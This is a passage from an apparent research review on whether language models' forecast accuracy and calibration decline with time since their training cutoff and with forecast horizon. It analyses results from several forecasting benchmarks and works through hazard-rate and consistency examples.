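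In other tasks, models made the opposite error and predicted too much change. When they predicted the probabilities that households would state for future events, none beat the baseline of repeating the household's previous report. About 27% of households in the standard versions of these tasks gave exactly the same probabilities as before. The models also overestimated the response to a permanent 10% rise in income. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of the gain, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

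### Explaining the disagreement

Lack of skill probably accounts for much of the difference between Daily Oracle and FORECAST. When a model's accuracy is near chance, a flat trend is almost no evidence of how quickly useful knowledge goes out of date. Even within Daily Oracle, the better models had more accuracy to lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 81% to 64% on true/false questions between 2020 and 2024, while Gemma 2 fell only from 59% to 56%, and guessing would score 50%. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that newer and stronger models decline faster, but it measures time from a model's release, so it counts the months between cutoff and release as part of the model's past.

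Dai and colleagues also tested true/false questions from forecasting sites, and found no clear trend on those. Before October 2022, there were only about 26 usable questions a month, so the standard error of a month's accuracy is about 10 percentage points, enough to hide a decline of a few points a year. Later periods also had more sports questions, and this change in subject mix could hide a real trend or create a false one.

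Accuracy should decline less on slow-changing subjects, and some direct evidence supports this. Zhu and colleagues measured how well models predicted newly published text and found that performance was stable on new Wikipedia articles but got worse over time on BBC news. They had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples from each source, and it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia texts historical and 92% of the BBC texts recent. The stable results on household behaviour fit this pattern, although the current facts in those prompts may be enough to explain the stability.

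Language models write the wrong options for Daily Oracle's multiple-choice questions, which could hide some of the fall in accuracy over time. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these options may be less plausible than the true answer, and an implausible option does not become harder to rule out as a model's data gets older. That would help explain how GPT-3.5 still scored 43% in 2024, more than two years after its cutoff, when guessing would score 25%. But the wrong options cannot have caused the decline in Daily Oracle, because accuracy fell further on the true/false questions, which have no such options. Part of that larger fall came from models such as Mixtral 8x7B, which refused to answer more and more often. The researchers counted refusals as errors, but accuracy still fell when they left refusals out.

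Errors in the cutoff date can make a sudden drop in accuracy look gradual. Training data covers its last months thinly, so a model's accuracy can start to fall before the stated cutoff. This matches the gentle decline that Dai and colleagues saw in the months before the cutoff. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. But an error of a few months could not hide a strong trend in GPT-2's results, because its questions span several years.

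The wording of a question can also make accuracy fall more slowly. One Daily Oracle question asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial in April 2024 will be someone other than Michael Cohen. This wording gives a model whose data ends in 2021 much of the news it lacks, including the trial's existence, place and date, and Cohen's likely role as the witness. A question like "Who is the minister?" contains no such information. GPT-3.5 lost less than two points of accuracy a year beyond its cutoff on the news questions, but a model naming ministers who serve four years on average would lose 17 points between the first year and the second. A developer who set a model's confidence from its results on news questions would make it far too confident about who holds office.

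## Does confidence fall as accuracy falls?

A model can become less accurate after its cutoff and stay calibrated, provided its confidence falls too. If its accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 75% to 65%, its average confidence in its answers should also fall from 75% to 65%. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows whether confidence has fallen enough, and a positive difference means the model is overconfident.

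A model's overconfidence may be unrelated to time. The model might be 10 points too confident about everything, including events in the week after its cutoff, and a developer could correct this by lowering its confidence by the same amount at every date. But if the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points soon after the cutoff to 25 points two years later, the model is failing to allow for elapsed time, and a correction that works in the first month will be far too small after two years.

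Forecasts must be compared at different distances from the latest data to show whether overconfidence grows, because constant and growing overconfidence can produce the same average over a period. Suppose two forecasters give 90% prediction intervals for quantities that follow a random walk, at one to five months from their latest data. Anna's intervals have the right width at one month but never widen, so they contain the truth 90%, 76%, 66%, 59% and 54% of the time, or 69% on average. Ben widens his intervals at the right rate but always makes them 38% too narrow, so they contain the truth 69% of the time in every month.

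### Overconfidence within one period

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. The 300 test questions resolved over a 46-day period in October and November 2025, after the cutoffs Nel lists for the models. Since 40% resolved "yes", a forecaster who always said 40% would have a Brier score of 0.24. Nel gave the models no information beyond each question and its resolution criteria, and instructed them to be calibrated.

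| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 | 0.339 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 | 0.346 |

Nel concludes that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate and that extended reasoning made calibration worse, but the last two columns probably exaggerate the other four models' errors. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is "yes", so a model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2's accuracy scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly reported confidence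 in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

The average-confidence column largely avoids this problem because it counts forecasts of 10 and 90 alike as 90% confidence in an answer. By that measure, the models were overconfident by 5 to 16 points. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The evidence against extended reasoning is weak because Nel did not test GPT-5.2 with less reasoning, and GPT-5.2's gap is smaller than Qwen3's.

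KalshiBench can detect general overconfidence, but its 46-day period is too short to show whether overconfidence grows with distance from the training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 had the earliest of the listed cutoffs and the smallest gap, but this is weak evidence about the effect of distance because the five models come from five developers and differ in many other ways.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search news articles from January to August 2025. The share of intervals that contained the true answer ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals would have to be 1.3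 to 1.9 times as wide to contain 90% of the answers.

All the models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, though some adjusted much more than others. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model gives the interval 80 to 120 for two quantities that turn out to be 50 and 150. The midpoint is off by 50 both times, but relative to the true value, the error is 100% and the width 80% for the first quantity, compared with 33% and 27% for the second. The larger relative error goes with the larger relative width even though the intervals are identical.

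Another result in the paper shows more clearly that the models widened their intervals too little. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions. If the intervals had widened enough to match the difficulty, coverage would have been the same in both groups.

Qin and Andriushchenko also varied the reasoning effort within the same model, which is a better test of its effect than Nel's. More reasoning mostly helped, at least for intervals. Between low and high effort, coverage rose from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed between 76% and 78% for GPT-5.1.

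The newest articles were from August, so a question could resolve up to about five months after the models' latest news. Qin and Andriushchenko do not report coverage by month of resolution, so their results would fit forecasters like Anna, whose intervals never widen, or like Ben, whose intervals are always too narrow.

### Calibration before and after the cutoff

Comparing events on either side of a model's cutoff comes closer to answering the question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of its benchmark's four question types allow a simple calibration check: choosing which of four methods will solve a problem, saying whether a certain result will appear by a given date, and predicting the month in which it will appear.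 The yes/no comparison uses equal numbers of true statements from published abstracts and versions that a language model has altered to make them false.

The researchers measured calibration on a sample of 500 events and split them by each model's cutoff: August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2024 for DeepSeek R1 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives each model's results without web search for events before and after its cutoff.

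| Question type | Model | ECE | Brier score | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | GPT-5.4 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.114 → 0.133 | +0.003 → −0.005 |
| Choice of method | DeepSeek R1 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.279 → 0.353 | +0.246 → +0.332 |
| Choice of method | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.166 → 0.202 | −0.051 → −0.008 |
| Yes/no, true | GPT-5.4 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.238 → 0.242 | +0.067 → +0.071 |
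| Yes/no, true | DeepSeek R1 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.186 → 0.146 | +0.213 → +0.045 |
| Yes/no, true | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.370 → 0.391 | +0.401 → +0.448 |
| Yes/no, altered | GPT-5.4 | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.350 → 0.296 | +0.338 → +0.211 |
| Yes/no, altered | DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 → 0.564 | 0.397 → 0.442 | −0.039 → +0.141 |
| Yes/no, altered | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.266 → 0.213 | +0.053 → −0.119 |
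| Date | GPT-5.4 | 0.321 → 0.339 | 0.190 → 0.188 | +0.321 → +0.339 |
| Date | DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 → 0.278 | 0.280 → 0.156 | +0.494 → +0.278 |
| Date | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.311 → 0.251 | 0.171 → 0.131 | +0.311 → +0.251 |

ECE rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, but three of those rises were 0.006 or less, and the average over all twelve fell slightly. Overconfidence was substantial both before and after the cutoff, with no consistent increase after it.

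The choice-of-method questions are the most informative, because accuracy on them fell for all three models. Average confidence is the accuracy plus the gap. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 85% to 82%, and its confidence fell by about as much. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but its confidence fell only from about 92% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 77% to 72%, while its confidence stayed just above 71%. Because it had been underconfident before the cutoff, the drop in accuracy improved its calibration.

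These differences could easily be due to chance. R1 had only 119 events before its cutoff, and on the full benchmark its accuracy fell by 3 points instead of 10. ECE also tends to be higher in small samples. In a group of 12 events with a 70% chance each, the observed frequency will typically be off by about 10 points by chance, compared with 6 points in a group of 40. The comparison is also less reliable for Sonnet 4.5, because its training data runs to July 2025 and may cover some of the events counted as after its cutoff.

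The yes/no results are harder to interpret because each row contains only true statements or only false ones. A forecaster who says "yes" to ten events with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated if seven happen. But she would appear underconfident by 30 points if scored only on those seven, and overconfident by 70 points if scored only on the other three. Much of the change in these rows may therefore come from a change in how often models answer "yes". Accuracy over true and altered statements together was close to 50% both before and after the cutoff, so there was no real decline in accuracy for confidence to match.

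R1's large improvement on dates may also be misleading. The models tend to predict that results will appear later than they do, and many of their guesses fall on the same few dates. Later events can therefore be closer to those guesses even if the model has no more information about when they will happen.

Web search did not reliably improve calibration. For events after the cutoff, searching only older pages raised ECE on choice-of-method questions from 0.041 to 0.082 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.040 to 0.052 for Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 0.332 to 0.309 for R1. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 77% with these pages, while its confidence stayed at about 82%. Unrestricted search, which could find the answer, lowered ECE to 0.020 for GPT-5.4 and 0.169 for R1, but raised it to 0.088 for Sonnet 4.5.

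On altered statements, unrestricted search raised GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.211 to 0.527. One of these statements was a true finding about metal catalysts with an added condition that the particles were smaller than 2 nanometres. The model found the original paper and answered "yes", overlooking the condition. A model that finds an article that nearly matches the question can become more confident without having better grounds for its forecast.

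Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made a similar comparison with 3,000 questions from Polymarket. They compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, and gave the models nothing but the question. For Claude Opus, they also split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variance of outcomes.

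The calibration error, which is the average squared difference between forecast and observed frequency, fell from 0.023 to 0.012. This corresponds to a drop in the typical error from 15 to 11 percentage points. Discrimination also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034. The model became worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones but no more overconfident, as we would hope from a forecaster with less information. The Brier score still improved, from 0.207 to 0.193, because the later outcomes were more one-sided and so had lower variance.

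The average correlation between the errors of the four Claude models in the study also rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li, Li and Cong suggest that the models were all hedging toward base rates on events they had not seen. However, the 95% ranges for the two calibration errors overlap, so calibration may not have changed.

Two questions from Li and colleagues' study of Metaculus tournaments illustrate how a model can hedge this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, before its cutoff, and cited details of the ratification. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a space exploration agreement, in June 2025, it estimated that about one country signed per month and answered 67%. That rate implies a chance of 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. No country signed, but 67% was a reasonable forecast if the rate was right.

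Both before-and-after studies can detect a change in confidence at the cutoff, but they cannot show whether overconfidence keeps growing after it, because each groups all later events together. Li, Li and Cong name this as a limitation of their work.

### Missing and false memories

A model's confidence does not always fall when its knowledge runs out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' accuracy on facts from each calendar quarter with how often they claim to remember those facts. It reports that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the delay was only one quarter. These two models and GPT-5 also claimed knowledge less often than they answered correctly, so models can be underconfident as well as overconfident.

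A model's later training also affects how it expresses ignorance. Among the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, refusal rates on events after the detected cutoff ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Token probabilities can also stay high when accuracy falls. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model correctly answered 62% of questions about well-known facts, 33% about obscure ones and 19.5% about facts from after its cutoff. The average token probability in its answers barely changed, at about 89%, 86% and 87% respectively. This is only a rough measure of confidence, because it depends on wording as well as content and the post-cutoff answers include 147 fluent refusals.

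A model may also base a forecast on a past event it misremembers. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four models on 1,300 Polymarket questions that had closed in 2023 or 2024 and 1,350 that were still open. For each question, they found the ten most similar closed questions and checked whether the model recalled the right outcome with accurate details, recalled the right outcome but got details wrong, recalled the wrong outcome, or said it had no memory of the event.

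Wrong memories were more strongly associated with worse forecasts than missing ones were. Compared with a partly correct memory, each wrong memory among the ten was associated with about 0.020 higher squared forecast error, and each missing memory with about 0.007. Fully correct memories were no better than partly correct ones. This suggests that a model that misremembers how a past coalition crisis ended may forecast the next crisis worse than a model with no memory of the earlier one. But the study is observational, and the researchers acknowledge that poor coverage in the training data could cause both the bad memories and the bad forecasts.

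Across the study's closed questions, where the researchers scored forecasts against actual outcomes, better recall of similar events went with lower error. But the events in these questions happened before the models' cutoffs, so the "forecasts" may include some memory of the answer. The open questions had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured error as each forecast's distance from the market price. Better recall went with smaller squared and absolute distances, but had no clear relationship with log loss, which penalises confident errors more heavily. A model can also agree with the market when the market is wrong. The paper does not clearly state which questions it uses to compare wrong memories with missing ones.

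Bhaskara and colleagues did not test whether errors grow with time. Their open questions close between September 2026 and the start of 2030, so their data could help test this once enough questions have resolved.

### The cost of hedging everything

Moving every forecast toward 50% can reduce overconfidence, but it often makes forecasts worse. On Li, Li and Cong's later questions, always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate would give 0.216, while the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base-rate score implies that the less common answer came up about 32% of the time, so always forecasting 50% would also be miscalibrated by about 18 points.

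A model can have the right average confidence and still give the wrong probabilities for different kinds of question. Suppose it answers 100 questions eighteen months after its cutoff. Fifty are about capital cities, and each has a 99.9% chance of still having the same answer. The other fifty are about ministers who serve four years on average, so the last known answer has a 69% chance of still being right. If the model gives every answer 84% confidence, it will be calibrated over the whole set but underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the ministers. Its expected Brier score will be 0.131, compared with 0.107 if it gives each group the right probability.

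*HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented citations. GPT-5.1 rejected 76% of the genuine papers that the benchmark treats as later than the model's cutoff. The researchers then added a reminder to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than the training data. GPT-5.1 stopped rejecting genuine new papers when it gave a verdict, but it also became uncertain about 53% of the older citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged more selectively with the same reminder, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the newer citations and only 9% of the older ones. A reminder can therefore make a model more cautious without improving its judgment of when to be cautious.

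Intervals have the same problem, because a range from zero to a trillion will nearly always contain the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko also score each 90% interval by its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Widening an interval improves the score only if it reduces the penalty for misses by more than the added width. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% compared with 75.3%) but a better score, because its intervals were more precise.

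### Plotting calibration by month

No published study appears to plot the calibration error of language-model forecasts against months since the training cutoff. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) makes a similar plot for models that predict clicks on advertisements, using days instead of months. The researchers predicted that calibration error (ECE) would grow with distance from the training period, but it did not rise steadily. They had only ten days of data and two training periods, so they could not separate the effects of distance, date and day of the week.

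To test whether a language model's confidence falls as its accuracy falls, researchers would need each forecast's probability and outcome, and the dates the question was asked and resolved. They should keep the forecast horizon constant, perhaps at two months, and use a similar mix of questions from every month for at least two years after the cutoff. They could use questions that have already resolved, giving the model each question's original date, because a model with fixed weights and no search access cannot learn later outcomes. They should treat the first few months after the cutoff separately, in case the stated cutoff is wrong.

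The study would also have to be large. If accuracy is about 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points with 100 questions. Detecting a 5-point increase in that gap between two periods would take about 1,000 questions in each period, and more if a single shock affects many of the questions.

Changes in question difficulty would distort this plot less than a plot of accuracy. If later questions are harder, a calibrated model will be less accurate but also less confident, and the gap will stay at zero. But a model that is more overconfident on hard questions would show a growing gap even if the age of its data made no difference. Human forecasts or market prices from each question date would help rule out question difficulty as the cause.

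The two Qwen2.5 models in Li, Li and Cong's study have training data that ends around October 2023, and the researchers already have the models' forecasts for questions that resolved as late as 2026. Sorting those forecasts by month would give a rough first version of the plot.

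## Do forecasts change properly as the resolution date moves further away?

Researchers can study the forecast horizon separately from the time since cutoff by fixing the question date and varying the resolution date. People who follow the news are uncertain mostly because of the horizon, so their record is a useful benchmark for models.

### How people do over longer horizons

One simple check is to plot the average Brier score against the time left until a question resolves. Metaculus is well suited to this because it records how the community's forecast changes over the life of each question. A second line can show the score the same forecasts would get on average if they were perfectly calibrated, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a forecast of *p*. If the actual scores are higher than this line, the forecasters were overconfident.

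PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, has more long-range forecasts. Those made less than a year ahead have an average Brier score of 0.162; they would have scored 0.138 if perfectly calibrated. For those made more than five years ahead, the figures are 0.140 and 0.118. The more distant forecasts had better (lower) scores, and both groups exceeded their calibrated scores by about the same amount.

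This comparison can miss a bias toward "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that happen half the time, and 30% to an equal number of events that happen 10% of the time. Every probability is 20 points too high, but the actual and expected Brier scores are both 0.21, because she is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. Forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook seem to have such a bias, and it seems to grow with the horizon. They may be reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible event that has years to happen.

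*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, found almost no relationship between how far ahead a forecast was made and its Brier score, across about 48,000 data points from Metaculus (correlation 0.02) and 44,000 from PredictionBook (−0.02). Questions that stayed open longer did not have worse average scores either. The expected pattern, with later forecasts generally more accurate, appeared on both sites only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question.

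The likely reason is that long-running questions are of a different kind. For example, a site might have 100 questions about close votes, which open three months before the vote, and 100 about dramatic events that could happen within three years but rarely do. Forecasters might score 0.20 at the start and 0.10 in the final week on the votes (lower is better), and 0.05 and 0.02 on the dramatic events. Forecasts made three years ahead, which are all about dramatic events, would then average 0.05, and those made in the final week would average 0.06. Accuracy would seem to get slightly worse as the resolution date approaches, although it improved on both kinds of question.

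Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem, but the horizon has to be measured to a date known in advance, such as the question's scheduled deadline. Suppose an event has a constant 5% monthly hazard and the question closes after twelve months. With nine months left, a good forecaster gives a probability of 36%. If the event happens a month later, the question resolves "yes" early, and an analyst who counts back from that date will record the 36% as a forecast made one month ahead. If the event never happens, the forecast one month before the deadline is 5%. All the 36% forecasts recorded as "one month ahead" therefore come true, and even a perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated.

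*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes a more direct test of whether people account for the horizon. Forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad government in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Doubling the time barely changed ordinary forecasters' estimates, which were 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the most accurate people in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave 15% and 24%. At a constant hazard rate, 15% over three months becomes 28% over six, but a somewhat lower figure is reasonable because a government that survives the first three months has shown some resilience.

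### Benchmarks with several horizons

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, deliberately varies the horizon. Every two weeks, it asks models 500 yes/no questions. Half come from forecasting platforms, and half are generated from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from September 2025 that resolve after one month, three months and a year. For the data questions, the prompt includes the latest value, which is usually about ten days old. The time from that value to the resolution date is therefore usually only about ten days longer than the horizon, however old the model's training data is.

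A longer horizon should affect these questions differently. One is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record, which becomes less likely as the date moves further away. Another is whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen. If that measure follows a random walk without a trend, the probability should stay near 50% at every horizon. For a share index that gains 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, the chance of a rise is about 54% over a month and 65% over a year. A model should be more confident that the index will rise over the longer horizon, even though its prediction interval for the price should be wider.

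In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected from the trend that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have come out since then, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on language models as competitive with expert human forecasters.

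The 2025 scores combine all horizons, so they do not show whether models adjust their forecasts properly for more distant dates. GPT-4.5's score is also a poor measure of its own forecasting ability, because on questions from forecasting platforms its prompt included the current market forecast, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. If a model copies the market, its forecasts will change with the horizon only as the market's do.

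ForecastBench could provide a more direct test, because it sometimes includes the same data question with several resolution dates in one round. Yuan and colleagues kept all of these versions in their test set of 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. Comparing calibration across horizons would show whether it worsens at longer ones, with the underlying question held constant.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi using Prophet Arena, which repeats its questions as the resolution date approaches. Each model received the same news and the current market prices. Brier scores generally improved closer to resolution for both the models and the market. Several leading models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market did better shortly before resolution. A model could have matched the market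 by repeating the price in its prompt, so departing from that price apparently made the models' forecasts worse in the final hours.

The mix of events can distort the curve too. About 76% of the events were in sports, which seem harder to predict. In an analysis of a slightly earlier set of events, the market's Brier score was 0.188 overall but 0.149 in a subset with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and other topics. If distant forecasts include fewer sports events than near ones, the curve will make distant forecasting look easier than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with the market, because both forecast the same events.

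The researchers report calibration error only for all horizons combined. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market, but this average could hide overconfidence at long horizons and underconfidence at short ones. Models also seem to share the human bias toward "yes". In a test on 100 events, the researchers asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" and combined the two answers, which improved calibration for four of the models.

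### What two deadlines imply about the rate

Comparing forecasts of the same event for two deadlines can reveal an error before either deadline arrives. Anything that happens by June has also happened by December, so "by June" cannot be more likely than "by December". This rule does not apply to questions about the situation on a particular day, because inflation, for example, can be above 3% in June and below it in December.

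The two probabilities also imply a hazard rate for the time between the deadlines. Let *p*₁ be the probability for the earlier deadline and *p*₂ the probability for the later one. If the event has not happened by the first deadline, the chance that it happens before the second is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁).

Suppose that at the end of December a model gives a minister a 30% chance of leaving office by the end of June and a 32% chance of leaving by the end of the following December. The later date correctly has the higher probability, but the two forecasts imply that a minister who survives until July has only a 3% chance of leaving in the next six months. The monthly hazard rate would have to drop from about 5.9% to 0.5%.

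Suppose that in January a model gives a prime minister a 30% chance of leaving office by June and barely more by December. This could be right if a confidence vote in the spring will decide her future. Without a reason like that, her chance of leaving in any given month should stay roughly the same, and a 30% chance by June should go with about 51% by December. Ordinary forecasters made the same kind of error when they gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Those figures imply that if the government survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

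A model that makes this error may be estimating how likely the minister is to lose office while largely ignoring the date, so that it gives roughly the same probability for any deadline. An ordering test will catch this only when random variation happens to put the two answers in the wrong order.

### How often models get the order wrong

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether models' forecasts stay in the right order over time for quantities that can only rise or only fall. They wrote 50 questions, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest or what the men's 100-metre record will be, and asked for predictions for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-4's answers were seriously out of order on 16% of the questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 42%.

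The threshold for a serious violation was lenient. A model that gave its first three answers in reverse order and the last two correctly would reach the threshold but not exceed it, so this would not count as a serious violation. The models are also old, and because the test used single predicted values, it could not show whether they became less certain about later years.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten kinds of logical check to models' probabilities. One check uses pairs of questions in which the first event implies the second, so the second should be at least as probable. For example, if something happens by June, it has also happened by December. Each question was put to the model separately, and a violation counted only if it was worse than giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. OpenAI's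 o1-mini failed on 27% of pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 18% of pairs based on news articles. GPT-4o failed on 7% of pairs about events up to 2028. Because these figures come from different models and questions, they do not show that a longer horizon makes it easier to order the probabilities correctly.

Models did much worse on some of the other checks. For example, o1-mini's probabilities for an event and its opposite did not add up to about 100% in more than half of cases. A model can therefore order most pairs correctly and still give unreliable individual probabilities.

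Another of the ten checks would test deadline forecasts more strictly. The model gives the chance of one event, the chance of a second event given the first, and the chance of both, which should equal the product of the other two. In the minister's case, a researcher could ask, "If she is still in office at the end of June, how likely is she to leave by the end of December?" The model's earlier answers imply 3%. If it now answers 25%, its answers are inconsistent, even though its two deadline forecasts were in the right order. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested on questions from forecasting sites, failures on this check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, compared with 0.51 for the ordering check. These correlations are partly due to better models tending to be both more consistent and more accurate.

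Models in Prophet Arena made far fewer ordering errors. Yang and colleagues took nested outcomes, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000, and calculated the share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities were in the right order, counting equal probabilities as correct. The share ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. But Prophet Arena asks each model for forecasts of all the outcomes of an event, apparently in one reply, so the model can compare the numbers as it writes them. It can't do this when a user asks about June today and December tomorrow.

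Newer models still make ordering errors when they answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it the ForecastBench questions, along with related questions written by another model. Some of these formed chains in which each event implied the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. Neighbouring forecasts in these chains were out of order by 1.9 percentage points on average. This average counts correctly ordered pairs as zero.

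The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts together, using GPT-5.1's reasoning for each one. The table compares this method with some alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Same, without a training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −37% |
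| Same, without access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all inconsistencies | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Every forecast pushed away from 50% | +1.7% | +5% |

Averaging ten forecasts of the same question removed about half of the ordering errors, which suggests that random variation between answers caused much of the problem. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from access to the reasoning. The penalty for inconsistency removed many more ordering errors but made no clear difference to accuracy.

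An event is at least as likely to happen by December as by June. If a model gives 50% for June and 40% for December, the smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent moves both to 45%. But this implies a hazard rate of zero between June and December, which may be implausible. A better repair would use evidence about the event to choose a reasonable rate for those months.

### Why coherent forecasts can still be miscalibrated

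Forecasts can be coherent with each other without being calibrated to how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question never gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. The same is true of a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance of happening by June and a 2% chance by December when the true chances are 30% and 51%.

For the last row of the table, Yuan and colleagues pushed every forecast away from 50% by a fixed rule that turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. The rule never changes which of two forecasts is higher, so the same pairs were out of order before and after. An ordering test therefore gives both sets of forecasts the same result, even though the Brier score got worse.

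Paleka and colleagues found that removing inconsistencies could help or harm accuracy. They repeatedly adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 100%. After four rounds, the failure rate on the ordering check had fallen from 10% to 3%, but the Brier score had worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. When they instead made the model's answers agree across different wordings of a question, ordering failures fell to 2% and the Brier score improved to 0.175. Ordering failures fell in both cases, so the drop did not show whether accuracy had improved.

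Coherence tests also miss the frozen-world assumption. Suppose a model's data ended twelve months before the question date, and a user asks for the probability that the last minister it knows of will have left office six months from now, and twelve months from now. If ministers serve four years on average, a model that starts counting at the question date will answer 12% and 22%. These numbers are in the right order and imply a realistic, constant hazard rate. But the minister may have left during the missing year, so the right answers are 31% and 39%.

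Forecasts for several deadlines could still reveal this error if researchers also check when the implied risk begins. At a constant hazard rate, −ln(1 − *p*) rises linearly with time, from zero on the date when the forecaster last knew that the minister was in office. The line for answers of 12% and 22% reaches zero at the question date, so the model has ignored the missing year. The line for 31% and 39% reaches zero twelve months earlier, at the training cutoff. If the model has found a recent article that names the minister, the line should reach zero at the article's date.

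A researcher could run this test without waiting for any question to resolve. It would work best with many officeholders and at least three deadlines for each, because small errors in the probabilities can move the starting point by months. The questions must not reveal whether the officeholder is still in office. They should also avoid posts with an election or a fixed term ending before the last deadline, because the hazard rate would not be constant.

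## What do models trained only on old text show over decades?

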